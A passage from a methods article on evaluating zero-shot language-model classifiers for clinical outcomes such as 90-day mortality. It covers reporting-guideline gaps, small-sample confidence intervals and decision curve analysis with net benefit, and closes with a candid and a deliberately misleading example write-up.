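For tabular data, a conventional model is usually the better choice once there are enough labelled patients. XGBoost beat the zero-shot models in both the brain haemorrhage and epilepsy studies, and in the epilepsy study it had only about 46 cases to learn from in each round. It is also cheap to run and stays the same until the hospital retrains it. Kuo and colleagues could not identify the exact version of GPT-5.3 Instant they had used, so another hospital cannot be sure that a threshold of 0.86 would work the same way.

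A zero-shot model makes more sense when the useful information is in free text, or when the hospital has very few known outcomes. In Bigan and Dufour's tests, language models with examples in the prompt did better than conventional models when there were fewer than 50 labelled patients. With between 50 and a few hundred labelled patients, it is hard to predict which will do better. The labels needed to recalibrate a language model are also enough to try a simple logistic regression on a few well-chosen measurements, so a researcher can test both on the same held-out patients.

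## Reporting the result and deciding whether the classifier is useful

Readers can use the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives to check whether a classifier predicted only one class. They can also calculate prevalence, the predicted-positive rate and the scores of both constant baselines from these counts, but a paper should report those values anyway because few readers will do the arithmetic. If researchers tested several models, prompts or thresholds, each combination needs its own confusion matrix.

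The counts don't show how the researchers obtained the labels, so a paper also has to give the exact prompt, the model version, the threshold and how the researchers chose it, and what they did with refusals and unreadable answers. If it reports an AUC, it should specify whether they calculated it from scores or labels. If the model produced scores, the paper should include a calibration plot.

### What the reporting guidelines require

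Many medical journals recommend TRIPOD, a family of checklists for studies of prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, updated the main checklist for machine learning but did not consider large language models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, then adapted it to them. Neither checklist covers everything a reader needs to rule out one-class prediction:

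| Item | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | No | No |
| Numbers with and without the outcome | Yes | Yes, for evaluations on patient data |
| Predicted-positive rate | No | No |
| Both constant baselines | No | No, only a general item on comparisons |
| Threshold and how researchers chose it | Only for studies that develop a model | Yes |
| AUC from scores or labels | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
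| Calibration | Only as an example of a measure | No |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No |
| Exact prompt | No | Details of the prompt and its design, but not explicitly the full text |
| Model version | Not explicitly | Yes, plus the date of use for closed models |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | No, only a general item on missing data | No, only general items on missing data and on raw and processed output |

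TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to list the measures they used but leaves the choice to them. A paper on the cautious model could therefore report 100 deaths among 1,000 patients and an accuracy of 90.3% (95% interval 88.3% to 92.0%), and satisfy TRIPOD+AI without revealing that the model flagged only five patients. The performance item in TRIPOD-LLM refers back to a list of metrics for generated text, and that list does not apply to classification or forecasting. Gallifant and colleagues planned to review their checklist every three months, so researchers should check the current version.

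STARD 2015, an older guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, fills two of the gaps. It requires a table of test results against true outcomes and an account of how researchers handled indeterminate results. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* includes the same item because the table lets readers recalculate the prevalence and every reported measure of accuracy. A sensible approach for a zero-shot study is to follow TRIPOD-LLM and add these two items from STARD.

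Researchers do not always follow reporting guidelines. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than a fifth of 114 radiology studies from 2015 and 2019 included the table or explained what happened to indeterminate results. Language-model studies have similar gaps. None of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reported its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that many omitted details of the model and prompts.

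### Confidence intervals when cases are few

Suppose a pilot study includes 20 deaths and the model identifies none of them. Its recall is 0%, but the researchers cannot conclude that it would miss every future death. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not reflect this uncertainty. The standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bootstrapping, which recalculates recall on random resamples of the data, gives the same interval because every death it can resample is one the model missed.

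An exact interval instead includes every true recall that could plausibly have produced the result. If the model's true recall is r, it misses all 20 deaths with probability (1 − r)²⁰. This probability falls to 2.5% when r is 16.8%, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 17%. The model could therefore still find a seventh of all deaths, although the study rules out a recall as high as half.

The Wilson interval, used earlier for several studies, also works for small numbers. For x successes out of n, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

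[x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The table compares the three methods for this recall and for the cautious model's precision:

| Result | Estimate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 deaths found | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% |
| 4 of 5 flags correct | 80% | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99.5% |

The exact method tends to give wider intervals than necessary, but either that or Wilson's method is acceptable if the paper states which one it used. Even the lowest plausible precision, 28%, is well above the 10% death rate.

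Only more cases will make these intervals much narrower. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. At a prevalence of 10%, that means testing 1,000 to 2,000 patients. If a model found none of 100 deaths, the exact interval for recall would run from 0% to 3.6%.

### Net benefit

Even with a complete report, a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier needs to consider what staff will do for flagged patients and how harmful each kind of error is. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposes a way to include these harms without collecting data on costs.

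Suppose that the hospital plans to offer flagged patients a palliative-care consultation. A doctor first decides on a threshold risk t, the lowest risk of death at which the consultation is worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of a consultation for a patient who will die within 90 days, and H the harm of an unnecessary one, including the wasted time. At a risk of exactly t, the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

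t × B = (1 − t) × H, so H / B = t / (1 − t)

With a threshold risk of 10%, an unnecessary consultation is one ninth as bad as a missed death. Net benefit subtracts the false positives from the true positives, using this ratio as the exchange rate:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t / (1 − t)

For the four classifiers in the cohort of 1,000, a threshold risk of 10% gives:

- Always "no": 0/1,000 − 0/1,000 × 1/9 = 0
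- Always "yes": 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/9 = 0
- Cautious: 4/1,000 − 1/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.004
- Useful: 70/1,000 − 180/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.05

The useful classifier's net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding 50 deaths per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) also expresses net benefit as unnecessary interventions avoided, which suits a hospital that already offers everyone the consultation. Compared with that policy, the useful classifier spares 720 survivors per 1,000 patients a consultation but misses 30 deaths. Each missed death counts as nine unnecessary consultations, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 720 − (30 × 9) = 450 unnecessary consultations per 1,000 patients.

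A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold risks. It always includes two reference lines, "treat none" and "treat all", which are the same as always answering "no" and always answering "yes". A model that gives everyone the same label therefore lies exactly on one of these lines. These are some points on the curves for the cohort:

| Threshold risk | Treat none (always "no") | Treat all (always "yes") | Cautious | Useful |
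|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.004 | 0.061 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.125 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.286 | 0.004 | −0.007 |

"Treat all" crosses zero where the threshold risk equals the prevalence, which is why both constant answers score 0 at 10%.

The confusion matrix also shows at which threshold risks a set of labels is worth using. Labels beat "treat none" if their precision is above the threshold risk, and beat "treat all" if the death rate among patients labelled "no" is below it. The useful classifier has a precision of 28%, and 30 of the 750 patients it labels "no" die, or 4%, so it beats both constant answers at threshold risks between 4% and 28%. At a threshold risk of 2%, offering the consultation to everyone is better than using the labels.

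The classifiers in this table answer only "yes" or "no", so their labels stay the same at every threshold risk, whereas a model with scores would flag different patients as the threshold changed. The calibrated model described earlier flags nobody at a threshold of 50%, so its net benefit is 0. If doctors use its scores with a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.071, which is higher than the useful classifier's.

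Net benefit also explains why accuracy is so kind to a model that always answers "no". Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. This is the same as a threshold risk of 50%, at which:

accuracy = 1 − prevalence + net benefit

At that threshold risk, the useful classifier's net benefit is 0.07 − 0.18 = −0.11, and its accuracy is 0.90 − 0.11 = 0.79. Anyone who prefers "always no" for its higher accuracy assumes that an unnecessary consultation is as bad as a missed death.

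### Objections to net benefit

Van Calster and colleagues fault F1 for ignoring true negatives. They argue that net benefit does account for true negatives, through the exchange rate, even though its formula has no term for them. The harm of a false positive is the difference between treating a patient unnecessarily and correctly leaving that patient untreated, and the benefit of a true positive is the difference between treating a case and missing it.

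Many critics worry more about the threshold risk, because doctors and patients disagree about it. Vickers and colleagues answer that nobody can act on a predicted risk without some idea of what counts as high. Researchers should therefore agree on a reasonable range before looking at the curve, and not use the curve to pick a favourable threshold. Van Calster and colleagues tested an ovarian tumour model for which clinicians from different countries chose thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model's curve stayed above both reference lines throughout that range.

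If one model has a higher net benefit at a 5% risk threshold and another at 20%, the curve doesn't show which is better overall. Flores and colleagues note that averaging net benefit over the range works poorly because its scale changes with the threshold. They propose a version of the Brier score that averages the harm of errors over only the plausible thresholds. They also distinguish independent decisions from fixed quotas. If a nurse can telephone exactly 20 patients whatever their risk, the share of those 20 who have the outcome is a simpler measure than net benefit and ranks models in the same order.

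The formula also has no term for how well the intervention works, which instead affects the threshold risk. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's heart attack risk is at least 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A hospital that doesn't know whether its consultations help anyone therefore can't choose a threshold risk with much confidence, even with a decision curve.

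The effort and expense of running the model can matter too. To account for them, researchers can decide how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtract 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If the number is 200, they subtract 0.005. The cautious model then has a net benefit of −0.001, so the hospital would do better without it, while the useful classifier still has 0.045.

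Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, object that the method assumes people maximise expected benefit, which they often fail to do. They reformulate it in terms of the regret people feel after a wrong decision. Their objection matters for finding out what threshold a particular doctor or patient would choose, but it is weaker against using net benefit to decide which policy would be best for patients on average.

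Researchers also disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that it usually does not, because a doctor must decide now and should choose the option with the best expected result. They constructed a study of 600 men in which a well-calibrated model avoided the equivalent of 9 biopsies per 100 men at a threshold risk of 10%. The confidence interval for the model's advantage over biopsying everyone just included zero. At a threshold risk of 5%, even a study of 250,000 men would have had little chance of a statistically significant result.

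Vickers and colleagues cite an opposing editorial by Kerr and colleagues, who argue that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues accept that uncertainty should influence whether to do more research, and suggest reporting the probability that the model is the best option. They also expect good statistical evidence that the model works at all, such as an interval for its AUC that excludes 0.5.

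At a threshold risk of 10%, the cautious model, which rarely answers "yes", has a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody, but this result depends on only five flagged patients. If all five flags had been wrong, its net benefit would have been about −0.0006. Because the model changes so few decisions, it can do little harm or good compared with treating nobody. A paper should therefore report the number of flagged patients next to the net benefit, whether or not it also gives an interval.

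### One result, reported candidly and misleadingly

Both of these model paragraphs describe the cautious model, and all the figures in both are correct. The candid version assumes that the researchers collected only labels and that every answer was readable:

> We asked the model whether each of 1,000 patients would die within 90 days of discharge. The appendix gives the full prompt, the model version and the dates of the test. All 1,000 answers were usable. The model answered "yes" for only 5 patients (0.5%), although 100 (10%) died. It identified 4 of the deaths, missed 96, raised 1 false alarm and correctly labelled 899 survivors. Recall was 4% (95% Wilson interval 2% to 10%) and precision was 80% (38% to 96%). Accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.0% for always answering "no" and 10.0% for always answering "yes". At a risk threshold of 10%, net benefit was 0.004, compared with 0 for either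 constant answer. We collected only yes/no labels, so we cannot assess calibration or tell whether a different threshold would help. We do not recommend using these labels to select patients for follow-up.

The misleading version leaves out the deaths that the model missed:

> The zero-shot model predicted 90-day mortality with 90.3% accuracy, outperforming the majority-class baseline. Its specificity was 99.9%, its precision was 80% and its weighted F1 was 0.86. These results suggest that general-purpose language models could help clinicians identify high-risk patients at discharge.
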